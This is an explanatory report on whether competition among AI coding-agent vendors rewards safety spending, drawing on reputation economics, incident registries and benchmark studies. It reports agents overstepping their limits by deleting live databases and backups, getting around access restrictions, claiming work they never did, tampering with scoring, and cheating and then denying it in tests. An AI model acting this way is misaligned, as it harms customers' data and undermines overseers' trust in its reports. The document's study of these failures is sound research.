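# Whether competition among AI coding tools rewards or punishes safety investment

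## What are AI coding agents, and what would investing in their safety mean?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to finish a software task with little step-by-step direction. Earlier AI coding assistants suggested the next few lines of a program, which a programmer could accept or discard. An agent runs on the programmer's own computer or a rented server and can access most of what that machine can, which may include passwords and the database that a company's customers depend on. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used such agents at work at least weekly.

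Some agents have destroyed live data that nobody asked them to touch, including Replit's agent in 2025 and a Cursor agent working for the software company PocketOS in 2026. The companies that sell agents can spend money and effort to make such accidents rarer. It is not obvious whether that spending wins them business or loses it to rivals that spend less, and the answer affects how far anyone can rely on the market to solve the problem.

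### From a request to a live system

An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, permissions and instructions. The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" in much the same way, for the layer through which a model receives context and affects things outside itself.

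*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent, Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool request, such as a command to run. The harness carries out any tool request, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of rounds.

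Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that stops some customers from logging in. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent would run the test suite, read the error, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. A mistake at this stage does little harm because the user can undo it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, copies each file before editing it, and most teams also keep old versions of their code in a version-control system.

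Shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly, carry more risk because the agent can run any command that the developer could. While working on the login bug, for example, the agent might delete an old settings file as clutter. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They casually asked four agents to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four deleted the backup. They still completed the tidying, so a test that checked only whether the job was finished would have passed them.

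They call an action overeager when an agent working on a harmless task goes beyond what it was authorized to do. Formally, the action must fall outside what the request explicitly or implicitly authorizes, and it must either change something or read from a listed sensitive location, such as a folder of access keys. No attacker is involved, and the agent may be competent.

In the last stage of the login repair, the agent changes the live system. If the bug comes from a missing column in the customer accounts database, the agent writes a migration (a script that changes the database's structure) and runs it on the database that real customers are using. The saved copies of files can't reverse this change, and Anthropic warns that its undo feature cannot cover databases, outside services or deployments.

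The company that hosts a database now largely determines whether a wrong command can be undone. Abdelwahab, writing for the cloud host Railway, explains that a delete command sent through Railway's programming interface used to take effect immediately and could not be undone, while the same deletion made in the web dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. The agent in the PocketOS case had found a long-lived access token on disk and used the programming interface. Railway managed to recover the data anyway, and according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the 48-hour delay now applies to both methods.

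### Who makes the agents

A tool vendor sells a coding agent to users, and a model provider trains the AI model that the agent runs on. Anthropic (Claude Code), OpenAI (Codex) and Google (Antigravity) are both.

GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product, runs mostly on other companies' models. GitHub lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one of Microsoft's own, and Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GitHub cautions that Kimi may be less aligned than the other models on its list and advises customers to run their own evaluations before enabling it. Cursor built its business largely on other companies' models, but Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX, a model provider, had acquired it and that the two were building Grok models together. JetBrains sells its own agent, Junie, and also lets customers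 run several competitors' agents inside its editors. OpenCode is an open-source agent with no large company behind it. Replit sells an agent together with hosting and databases for the programs it writes, so Replit controls more of the process of building and running software than most.

These arrangements limit what each company can do about safety. A tool vendor that rents its model cannot retrain it, so it has to change the harness or choose a different model. The arrangements also make it harder to assign blame. When a Cursor agent deletes a database that Railway hosts, a buyer might reasonably hold Cursor, the model provider or Railway responsible, and any reputational damage may be split among them or fall on the wrong company.

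### What a vendor can spend on

Safety investment means the money, time or product convenience that a vendor gives up to make harm by its agent less likely or less severe. Convenience counts because it is often the largest of these sacrifices. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and argues that a weakness in any of them can undo good work in the rest. This report is about incentives, so it is more useful to sort safeguards by who controls them: the model provider, the tool vendor, the cloud or database service, or the customer.

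The model provider can train the model against overeager actions. Anthropic builds training scenarios in which the right course is unclear and reinforces pausing rather than making assumptions. The drawback is that an agent that stops at every doubtful point loses most of the autonomy people bought it for.

The oldest safeguard in the harness is the permission prompt, which blocks each risky command until the user approves it. It is less effective than it sounds. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the company gave 1,053 paid testers a session in which one prompt contained a plainly dangerous command, only 13.6% caught it.

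A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, whatever the model attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could run freely inside the boundary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that sandboxes also have drawbacks, since each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox can also leave some tools uncovered. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so third-party tools that users add have to enforce their own limits.

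Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI system that judges each proposed action. In an early test on 52 real overeager actions, the classifier missed 17%, and Anthropic advised against substituting it for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The company has since stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's computing, which is a direct form of safety investment.

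When Qu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in several harnesses, the share of runs with an overeager action ranged from 1.1% in the most cautious harness to 27.7% in the most permissive. They switched off permission checks, one of the products' main protections, so these figures are a poor guide to the rate in everyday use. Still, the difference suggests that a vendor that rents its model can make its product much safer or more dangerous.

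Cloud and database services can keep test data apart from live data and can make deletion slow. Replit separated its test and live databases after its agent wiped a customer's live one, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The agent's sessions now connect to the development database, as Replit's *Development and production* explains, and Replit's *Data recovery* describes scheduled backups that a customer can restore. Prisma, which makes database tools, went further. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that Prisma's new version has no reset command because agents kept wiping live databases.

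The customer decides which passwords the agent can reach, whether independent backups exist, and how clearly the request states what is off limits. Few people spell out the permitted scope in their requests, but doing so matters. In paired tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code took no overeager actions when the request spelled out the permitted scope, and took them in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed only that passage.

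Three further investments concern the product as a whole:

- Pre-release testing. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had the British safety company Apollo Research attack it for two weeks. Changes made in response lowered the share of attacks that the classifier missed from 12% to 7%.
- Fixing reported flaws. Vendors run disclosure programs through which outsiders report security holes, and engineers who repair them are not building features in the meantime.
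- Delaying a release. Anthropic judged the potential damage from its Claude Mythos Preview model too great to ship it in April 2026. A delay of this sort can be the most expensive safeguard of all, since rivals may sell a comparable product while the vendor waits.

### Who suffers the damage

The clearest case is harm to the paying customer. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched 16,586 issue reports from the public repositories of AI coding tools and models and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use, with no attacker present. Of these, 170 involved data loss, and 326 were rated high or critical on a five-point scale whose top score means immediate and irreversible harm. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset and found out six months later that the agent had picked an enterprise-grade database. The bill was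 $2,400 for a job that should have cost about $30. These are realized harms, meaning damage that someone suffered rather than damage that a test showed to be possible. Because the data come from people who chose to file a report, they show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

Other damage falls on third parties who deal with the customer but never chose the agent. Car-rental businesses run on PocketOS's software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, so the loss of its database affected them too. They can complain to PocketOS or leave it, and PocketOS can drop the agent. The vendor therefore faces some pressure from third parties, but it is delayed and weakened.

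Harm to the public has no such path. An agent may write a security hole into widely used software, and criminals may exploit it years later against people who have never heard of the vendor or its customer. A highly capable model may also help attackers directly. An externality is a cost that falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. Harm to third parties and harm to the public are both externalities, but only the third parties have a business relationship through which to push back. A market could thus lead vendors to protect their customers' databases while neglecting risks to everyone else.

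### Two hypotheses

The "care pays" hypothesis is that buyers punish vendors whose agents do harm and favor the others, so investing in safety raises a vendor's profit. The "care loses" hypothesis is that buyers choose mainly on speed, capability and price, and a vendor that gives up any of these for safety loses more business than its caution brings in.

A simple inequality separates them. Let *C* be the full cost of a safeguard, including sales lost because the product has become slower or more tiresome to use. Let *d* be the amount by which the safeguard lowers the chance of a serious incident. Let *R* be the reputational penalty, the future profit that a vendor loses because buyers or investors learn of a failure, and let *G* be the extra profit from buyers who pick the product for its safety. Leaving legal damages aside, care pays when

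*d* × *R* + *G* > *C*.

In an invented example, a safeguard costs $1 million and lowers the chance of an incident from 10% to 4%. If it attracts no new customers, it is worth buying only when an incident would cost the vendor more than about $16.7 million in future profit. If buyers never hear of incidents, or hear of them and stay, *R* is close to zero and *G* has to cover the safeguard's cost.

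Competition would appear to reward safety investment if a vendor lost renewals, new customers or share value after a publicized incident while comparable rivals did not, or if buyers paid more for an agent with better independent safety results at equal capability. It would appear to punish safety investment if customers stayed after serious incidents, market shares followed capability and price alone, or vendors loosened their safeguards because a less cautious competitor was gaining on them.

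Some of the most visible evidence fits both hypotheses. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. This could mean that users are giving up safety for speed, but the prompts caught so few dangerous commands in the company's own experiment that users who skip them may be giving up little. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode is also ambiguous. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, attacks through hidden instructions never succeeded against its models in auto mode and succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's model in a comparable mode of Codex. Anthropic probably wouldn't publish that comparison unless it thought some buyers cared about safety. But the announcement also promotes speed, reporting that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. A vendor would want a safeguard that also makes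 the product faster under either hypothesis, so the more informative cases are those in which users have to give something up for safety.

Repairs after an accident are weak evidence too. Replit and Railway both acted quickly, perhaps because they feared losing customers, but a vendor that had neglected safety because the market didn't reward it might also make a cheap fix once the damage was public. A vendor's spending on safety before an accident is better evidence.

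## When does fear of losing customers make a seller careful?

Whether a seller profits from being careful depends largely on *R*, the reputational penalty for a failure. Economists have studied what determines its size since 1970, often using examples such as used cars, appliances or aspirin, but their models apply to any product whose quality buyers can't check before paying. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) point out in *Seller Reputation* that reputation is especially important when quality is hard to measure and no contract can fully cover the outcome. The safety of a coding agent fits this description, since a customer may find out how an agent treats a live database only by giving it access to one.

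### Quality that buyers cannot see

The classic example is the used-car market. Sellers know whether a car is good or a "lemon" and buyers don't, so both kinds sell at the same price. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this can destroy a market completely. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. Lowering the price drives out the best remaining cars, and the same problem occurs at every price.

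When buyers judge a product by the average of its category, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers. If companies thought all coding agents were about equally risky, a vendor that made its own agent safer would gain little more than its rivals. Akerlof's remedies for this problem include guarantees, licensing and brand names. A brand name lets customers retaliate against a particular seller by buying less from it.

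### Why a careful seller needs a profit to lose

The threat of losing customers deters a seller from cheating only if those customers are profitable. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) model a market with nearly ideal conditions for reputation. No court enforces promises, but buyers share information freely, so a seller that cheats once loses all its future customers. Even then, a seller whose price only just covers its costs will cheat, because it makes no profit from the customers it would lose. To keep sellers honest, the price must exceed cost by enough that the profit they expect from future sales is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that consumers pay.

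Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that the premium also repays sellers for building a reputation. In the working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), the premium equals the interest rate per period times the difference in cost between the seller's product and the worst product it could sell. If a good product costs 100 to make, the worst one costs 80 and the interest rate is 10%, the premium is 2.

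The premium must be larger if buyers often fail to notice poor quality after purchase, and Shapiro uses safety features as an example. The formula then divides the interest rate by the chance that buyers notice. If they notice one time in five, a premium of 2 rises to 10. Long delays before buyers notice, or long gaps between purchases, also raise the required premium.

The profit a seller stands to lose can differ greatly from the profit in its accounts. In Klein and Leffler's model, new firms enter the market until the premium only just repays what sellers spent on their brands. Sellers then earn no more than a normal return, but they still have a reason to be careful because their brands are worth nothing once customers leave. A seller's stake is its future revenue minus the costs it could still avoid. A coding-agent vendor could therefore report heavy losses because of past spending on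 training and marketing and still have a lot to lose. A vendor whose subscriptions bring in less than they cost to serve has little at stake unless it expects its margins to improve.

Klein and Leffler also argue that a company with many products has more to lose, as long as customers who have a bad experience with one buy less of the others. By that reasoning, Google or Microsoft might have more to fear from a destructive coding agent than a company that sells only a coding agent.

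### The reputation condition

Suppose a seller earns a profit of *π* in every period and values a dollar received next period at *δ* dollars today, where the discount factor *δ* is between 0 and 1. Its future profit is then worth *δπ* + *δ*²*π* + *δ*³*π* + …, which equals *δπ* / (1 − *δ*).

Now suppose that the seller can save *s* by skimping on safety for one period. With probability *d*, buyers discover the skimping and blame the seller, which permanently loses a share *ℓ* of its business. The seller stays careful if the saving is no greater than the expected penalty:

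*s* ≤ *d* × *ℓ* × *δπ* / (1 − *δ*).

The saving *s* corresponds to the cost *C* in the earlier inequality, and *ℓ* × *δπ* / (1 − *δ*) to *R*. Here *d* also includes the chance that buyers hear of an incident and blame the right company. The condition leaves out *G*, the extra profit from buyers who choose a product for its safety.

If *π* is 10 and *δ* is 0.9, future profit is worth 90. If *d* is 0.3 and *ℓ* is 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.1 × 90 = 2.7, so any saving above 2.7 tempts the seller. That is only about a quarter of one period's profit. The threshold changes as follows when one part of the example changes:

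| Change to the example | Value of future profit | Largest saving the seller will resist |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 | 2.7 |
| Discovery and blame are twice as likely (*d* = 0.6) | 90 | 5.4 |
| Half the business leaves (*ℓ* = 0.5) | 90 | 13.5 |
| Profit per period halves (*π* = 5) | 45 | 1.35 |
| The seller is more patient (*δ* = 0.95) | 190 | 5.7 |
| The seller is much less patient (*δ* = 0.5) | 10 | 0.3 |

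If discovery were certain and every customer left, as in Klein and Leffler's model, the seller would resist any saving up to 90.

The threshold is the same for a seller that plans to skimp in every period, if the amount it saves by skimping shrinks in proportion to its business. Some safety costs do shrink this way, such as the computing for a classifier that checks each action. The salaries of a safety research team are harder for a small vendor to justify because they don't fall in proportion to its business.

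Strictly speaking, *d* is the extra risk of blame that comes from skimping. Careful sellers have accidents too, and buyers who can't distinguish neglect from bad luck will punish both. Buyers may also blame the wrong company, as could easily happen in the PocketOS case. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers can't tell which firm made a product, poor quality costs every firm in the industry future sales. If skimping has a 60% chance of causing a failure that buyers hear about, and they blame the right vendor half the time, then *d* is 0.3.

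### Leaving and complaining

The share of business a seller loses depends on what unhappy customers do. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining in the hope of improvement). In a later article with the same title, he recalled treating exit as generally requiring nothing of customers, except where they feel loyal, and voice as requiring time, effort and perhaps money. For a company that has built its work around one coding agent, complaining may be easier than leaving.

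Complaints help a vendor find out what went wrong, and public complaints also raise *d* by warning other buyers. Exit can reduce these complaints. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* describes a school whose most quality-conscious parents move their children to private schools. Their departure might prompt administrators to act, but the school loses the people most likely to press for improvement. A coding-agent vendor could similarly lose its most safety-conscious customers first and be left with those who rarely check what the agent does.

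Hirschman also discussed state-owned railways whose managers cared little about losing revenue because the government subsidized them. For those managers, *π* was close to zero. Investors who cover a vendor's losses could weaken the incentive in a similar way, although they would probably object if customers left in large numbers.

A seller can also lose business by failing to attract new customers. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models a market in which buyers judge quality imperfectly even after using a product. In the model, higher-quality firms end up with more customers, partly because fewer leave dissatisfied and partly because word of mouth brings in more.

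### Why competition can push either way

Competition raises *ℓ*, because unhappy customers can switch to a rival, but it also lowers *π*, because rivals force prices down. It therefore makes a seller more careful only if *ℓ* rises by a larger factor than *π* falls.

With *d* and *δ* still at 0.3 and 0.9, a seller with almost no competition earns 20 per period and would lose only 2% of its business after a failure, so its expected penalty is 1.08. With moderate competition, it earns 10 and would lose 10%, so the penalty is 2.7, as before. In a price war, it earns 2 and would lose 20%, so the penalty falls back to 1.08. These invented figures show how either too little or too much competition could weaken a seller's incentive to be careful.

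Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, argues that competition helps keep sellers careful. In the model, a firm can try hard and still fail through bad luck. A monopolist that always tried hard would eventually earn such a good reputation that customers attributed its failures to chance, and it could then slack off. Competition prevents this because customers will leave even a well-regarded firm if they think a rival is slightly better. In the basic version of the model, all of a firm's customers leave after a single bad result, so some careful but unlucky firms go out of business. The argument doesn't hold when switching to a rival is difficult or expensive.

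Rare accidents are a particular problem in Hörner's model, because the premium needed to keep firms careful depends on how much care improves their results. If care raises the chance of a good result from 49% to 98%, and *δ* is 0.9, the long-run premium is about 22% of the cost of care. If care raises the chance only from 99.5% to 99.9%, the premium is nearly 28 times the cost of care, which few buyers would pay. Serious coding-agent accidents are presumably rare for any one customer, so reputation may work poorly unless customers also learn from each other's accidents.

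Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, shows how price competition can undermine quality. Klein and Leffler had avoided the problem of price wars by assuming that buyers would take a discount as a sign of cheating. Kranton points out that this suspicion may be irrational, because a seller maintains quality to protect its future profits, and a temporary discount doesn't necessarily reduce those. If the discount attracts customers who stay, the seller has more to protect and buyers can trust the offer. But every seller can reason this way, and as they undercut one another, they eliminate the premium that gave them a reason to maintain quality. High quality then can't last unless sellers find some way to limit price competition.

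Price competition removes a seller's reason to be careful only if a price cut wins enough lasting business to pay for itself and doesn't make the seller's market share more erratic. A seller with unusually many customers is tempted to cheat them because it doesn't expect so many next time. In Kranton's formula, a firm whose best possible period brings twice its average business needs twice the price premium of a firm with steady sales. A vendor that sold a coding agent cheaply to attract developers who then stayed would be close to Kranton's case.

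Kranton calls the evidence on competition and quality sparse. A 1990 study by Rose found that more profitable American airlines were safer, especially among small carriers. This is consistent with the theory, although safe airlines might also be more profitable because passengers prefer them. By contrast, Domberger and Sherr found that competition in routine British legal services lowered prices and left customers more satisfied.

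### Fast growth and short horizons

Whether market growth makes a seller more careful depends on whether new customers hear about failures. Suppose the seller in the original example expects its business to triple, so that its future profit is worth 270. If new customers hear about failures and react as existing ones do, the expected penalty triples to 8.1. This is why Klein and Leffler find that firms with growing demand need smaller premiums to stay honest. If new customers never hear about failures, the seller will win them whether it skimps or not, so the expected penalty stays at 2.7, while skimping may save money on three times as many customers. Klein and Leffler also note that an inflow of uninformed buyers makes cheating more profitable.

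In a fast-growing market, new customers can outnumber those who leave after an accident. A vendor with 100 customers might lose 10 because of the accident and gain 30, ending with 120. Without the accident, it would have had at least 130. Rising sales therefore don't prove that buyers ignored the accident. They need to be compared with how fast the vendor would have grown without it.

A race for market share can also make sellers less patient. Suppose a startup has a 20% chance of going out of business each period for reasons unrelated to safety. This lowers its effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.72 and the value of its future profit from 90 to about 26. The largest saving it will give up to stay careful falls from 2.7 to about 0.8. A seller also pays for care immediately but is rewarded with a better reputation only after a lag, as *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller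 Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) emphasizes.

Klein and Leffler consider the extreme case in which everyone knows when a seller will close. The seller will cheat in its last period because it has no future sales to lose. Buyers expect this, so the seller also has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier period. If buyers know only that the seller will close someday, concern for its reputation can still deter it from cheating.

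Even a patient seller may skimp on testing if an earlier release wins customers who stay. Suppose releasing early permanently adds 5% to the seller's business. In the original example, that gain is worth 4.5, more than the expected penalty of 2.7. A higher *δ* would increase both numbers by the same factor, so greater patience wouldn't make the seller more careful. The penalty would exceed the gain only if discovery, blame or departure became more likely.

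### What the evidence needs to measure

Applying the condition to coding agents requires evidence on four quantities. They multiply together, so a very low value for any one of them can make the penalty negligible:

- Discovery: how likely buyers are to learn of harm that better safeguards would have prevented.
- Blame: how often they attribute the harm to the company that skimped, and not to the customer, the cloud host or another vendor.
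- Departure: how much existing and new business the vendor loses, compared with what it would otherwise have had.
- Profit at stake: how much that business would have earned above the costs the vendor could still avoid, and how heavily the vendor discounts the future.

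## Can buyers tell a safer coding agent from a riskier one?

Skimping on safety can hurt a vendor's reputation only if buyers find out about it. Buyers won't learn much from their own experience, because serious accidents are rare for any one customer. Suppose one agent destroys data once in 10,000 tasks and another once in 2,000. A team that runs 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no accident with the safer agent and a 61% chance with the riskier one. If the team started with no idea which agent it had, an accident-free record should leave it only about 60% sure that it had the safer one. Buyers therefore have to rely mostly on other customers' accidents, outside tests and the vendors themselves.

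### What incident collections can show

Collections of public reports pool the experience of many customers. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 records of accidents, attacks and security flaws involving AI agents of all kinds, covering 2022 to early September 2026. They searched 17 types of source, such as security advisories, news stories and court records, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record includes a quotation from a source they could open.

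In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved realized harm. It would be a mistake to read this as a 24% chance that an agent does damage. The share depends mostly on how events became public, as the counts for all 487 records show:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
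| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a security flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Security researchers often publish flaws before anyone exploits them, so their reports rarely involve damage. Accidents with no attacker tend to become public because they caused harm. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm, and excluding it raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%.

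Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or rank vendors, because it doesn't record how many times people ran each agent. If one vendor's agent had 20 reported accidents in 10 million runs and another's had 5 in 1 million, the first would look four times as dangerous by count, though its rate of reported accidents would be less than half the second's.

The counts also depend on who publishes. Vendors with well-developed disclosure programs appear more often, so a company can look worse because it invites outsiders to report problems. Successful safeguards rarely appear in the registry, and for 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain nothing about how any safeguard performed. The registry's creators also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells agent-security products.

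The 547 safety failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed are more relevant to someone buying a coding agent. The failures come from the public issue trackers of 13 AI models and coding tools, where users report problems. Three AI models voted on which reports described safety failures, which left 789 reports. The lead author and two annotators then read those and removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs.

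In 40% of the confirmed failures, the agent broke an explicit instruction. It irreversibly deleted data, code or system files in about a quarter, got around an access restriction in 18%, and claimed to have done something it hadn't in 16%. One failure can belong to several categories. The most common consequence was a degraded system (75%), followed by data loss (31%), a security breach (18%) and financial loss (9%). Almost two-thirds of the failures occurred while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software, which is everyday work for a coding agent.

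Many of the reports concern Claude Code. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to the tool's popularity and its busy issue tracker, so a buyer who compared raw counts would penalize Claude Code for both.

Even the typical severity of reported failures differs between collections. Al Hasan and Biswas rated about 60% of their cases high or critical. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* covers 3,607 user reports from GitHub and online forums. An AI classifier rated about 20% of these as significant or severe and 41% as causing no real damage, but nobody verified the events. The two projects also used different scales and filters.

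### Re-running known accidents

In an experiment, researchers can calculate how often an agent causes harm because they know how many times they ran it, a number that incident reports lack. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents as 108 offline tests, a project they call ROGUE-AI. Each test puts an agent in a copy of the reported situation with invented data. Nearly every test has a matched control meant to remove only the hazard blamed in the report. In the Replit case, for example, the hazard was a test suite that used the live database, so the control had the suite use a temporary one. After each run, a program checks whether harm occurred, because agents' own accounts are unreliable.

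Wang and colleagues ran most tests three times on each of five models. GPT-5.6-luna caused the reported harm in 18% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, GPT-5.6-sol in 25%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 31% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 33%. No model exceeded 1% in the controls. The researchers chose the test situations because an agent had already failed in them, so these rates are far higher than the failure rate in ordinary work.

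They report reproducing the harm in 89% of the tests, but that figure includes later attempts with older or weaker models and with revised versions of some tests. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 tests (53%).

Differences between test situations explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. In 18 tests, all five models caused harm, and in 51, none did. A customer might therefore reduce its risk more by keeping live passwords away from its agent than by switching vendors.

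Newer models can still be safer. Wang and colleagues also tried Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 tests it could complete. The other five models ranged from 15% to 35% on the same tests.

Only one part of the project compared products that customers can buy. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code through ten situations involving destructive actions, three times each, with approval prompts switched off. Each product caused harm in 3 of its 30 runs, and for both, all three were in the same situation, where files on the computer were only placeholders for photos stored online. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted what they took to be duplicates, so the original photos were lost.

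Ten situations are too few to show that the products are equally safe. One could be several times as dangerous as the other in situations the test didn't include. Switching off approval prompts also removed a safeguard that might differ between vendors.

Running a model through the whole set of tests costs between $0.54 and $47, and the tests are public, so any vendor or large customer could repeat them before adopting a new model. Because the tests are public, though, a vendor could also train its model to pass them without making it safer elsewhere.

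### Independent rankings

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, avoids this weakness by keeping its test items private. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan has tested 20 models on it and publishes the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

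*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 simulated environments. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Buyers of coding agents worry about accidents very much like this one. Tampering with a score is a different problem, but it also harms a customer who pays for a bug fix and gets a disabled test.

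Agents differ widely in how often they cheat. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, SpaceX's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did poorly.

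The seven models that cheated least in the ranking all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell two of the best-known coding agents. This is weak evidence that the market rewards safety, because the tracker is only days old and can't have influenced the purchases that made those companies successful. Both their sales and their low cheating rates might come from more capable models or larger research budgets. A better test would be whether vendors with poor scores now lose customers or hurry to improve.

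A vendor's name is also an unreliable guide to safety, because models from the same vendor can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The tracker also ranks models, but customers buy a model together with a harness. Qu and colleagues found that the harness can make the same model much safer or riskier, so a model's low cheating rate doesn't guarantee that every product built on it is safe. Customers of Cursor or GitHub Copilot, who can choose among several models, need to know both how the model behaves and what the harness allows.

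The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of each run, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. The tasks involve hacking, so the results may not carry over to routine programming. Still, a buyer can't simply look for a vendor whose models never cheat.

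### Certificates, system cards and outside evaluators

Corporate buyers often ask a software vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines the company's security controls. The auditor might check who inside the company can see customer data and whether departing employees lose their access. This matters to a customer whose source code passes through the vendor's servers. But the audit doesn't measure how often the agent deletes the wrong folder on the customer's computer, so vendors of safer and riskier agents could both earn a clean report.

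Published vulnerability records list security flaws that researchers have found in a product, and they mostly concern attacks. Attackers have played a small part in the accidents that agents have caused so far. In Wang and colleagues' catalog, 62 of the 72 incidents that did harm in the wild had no attacker. By contrast, researchers' demonstrations on shipped products involved an attacker in 88 of 89 cases. A buyer who studied only vulnerability records would learn much more about hidden instructions in web pages than about accidental deletions.

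A long list of flaws is also ambiguous. It may mean that a product is badly built, or that the vendor encourages researchers to look for problems and publishes what they find. How quickly a vendor fixes flaws may be more informative than how many its product has.

System cards, the reports that AI developers publish about tests of their own models, come closer to measuring how an agent behaves. They can describe experiments that outsiders lack the access to run. However, the developer chooses the tests and how to present them, and results from different developers are hard to compare. InternetUA notes that most public data on model safety still comes from developers' own evaluations. A tool vendor that rents a model can also point to the model provider's system card without having tested its own harness.

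Economists would expect an assurance to be informative if a careless company has more to lose by giving it than a careful one does. Giving outsiders access to internal records is such an assurance, since a company with more to hide takes a greater risk. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

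OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements make it harder for the companies to hide a serious problem. Readers can't judge the importance of anything the companies redact, although a company that removed embarrassing findings would risk a public dispute with its evaluators. For someone choosing a coding agent, the bigger limitation may be that evaluators who study whether a company's most advanced models are dangerous won't necessarily measure how often its coding agent damages a customer's files. The arrangements also cover only two model providers, and a smaller tool vendor may have no comparable way to prove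 that its harness is safe.

### What buyers say they want

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, developers ranked security or privacy concerns first among reasons to reject a technology, ahead of price. The question covered technology in general, so the answers may reflect fear of leaked data more than fear of an agent that wipes a database. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to rank security first.

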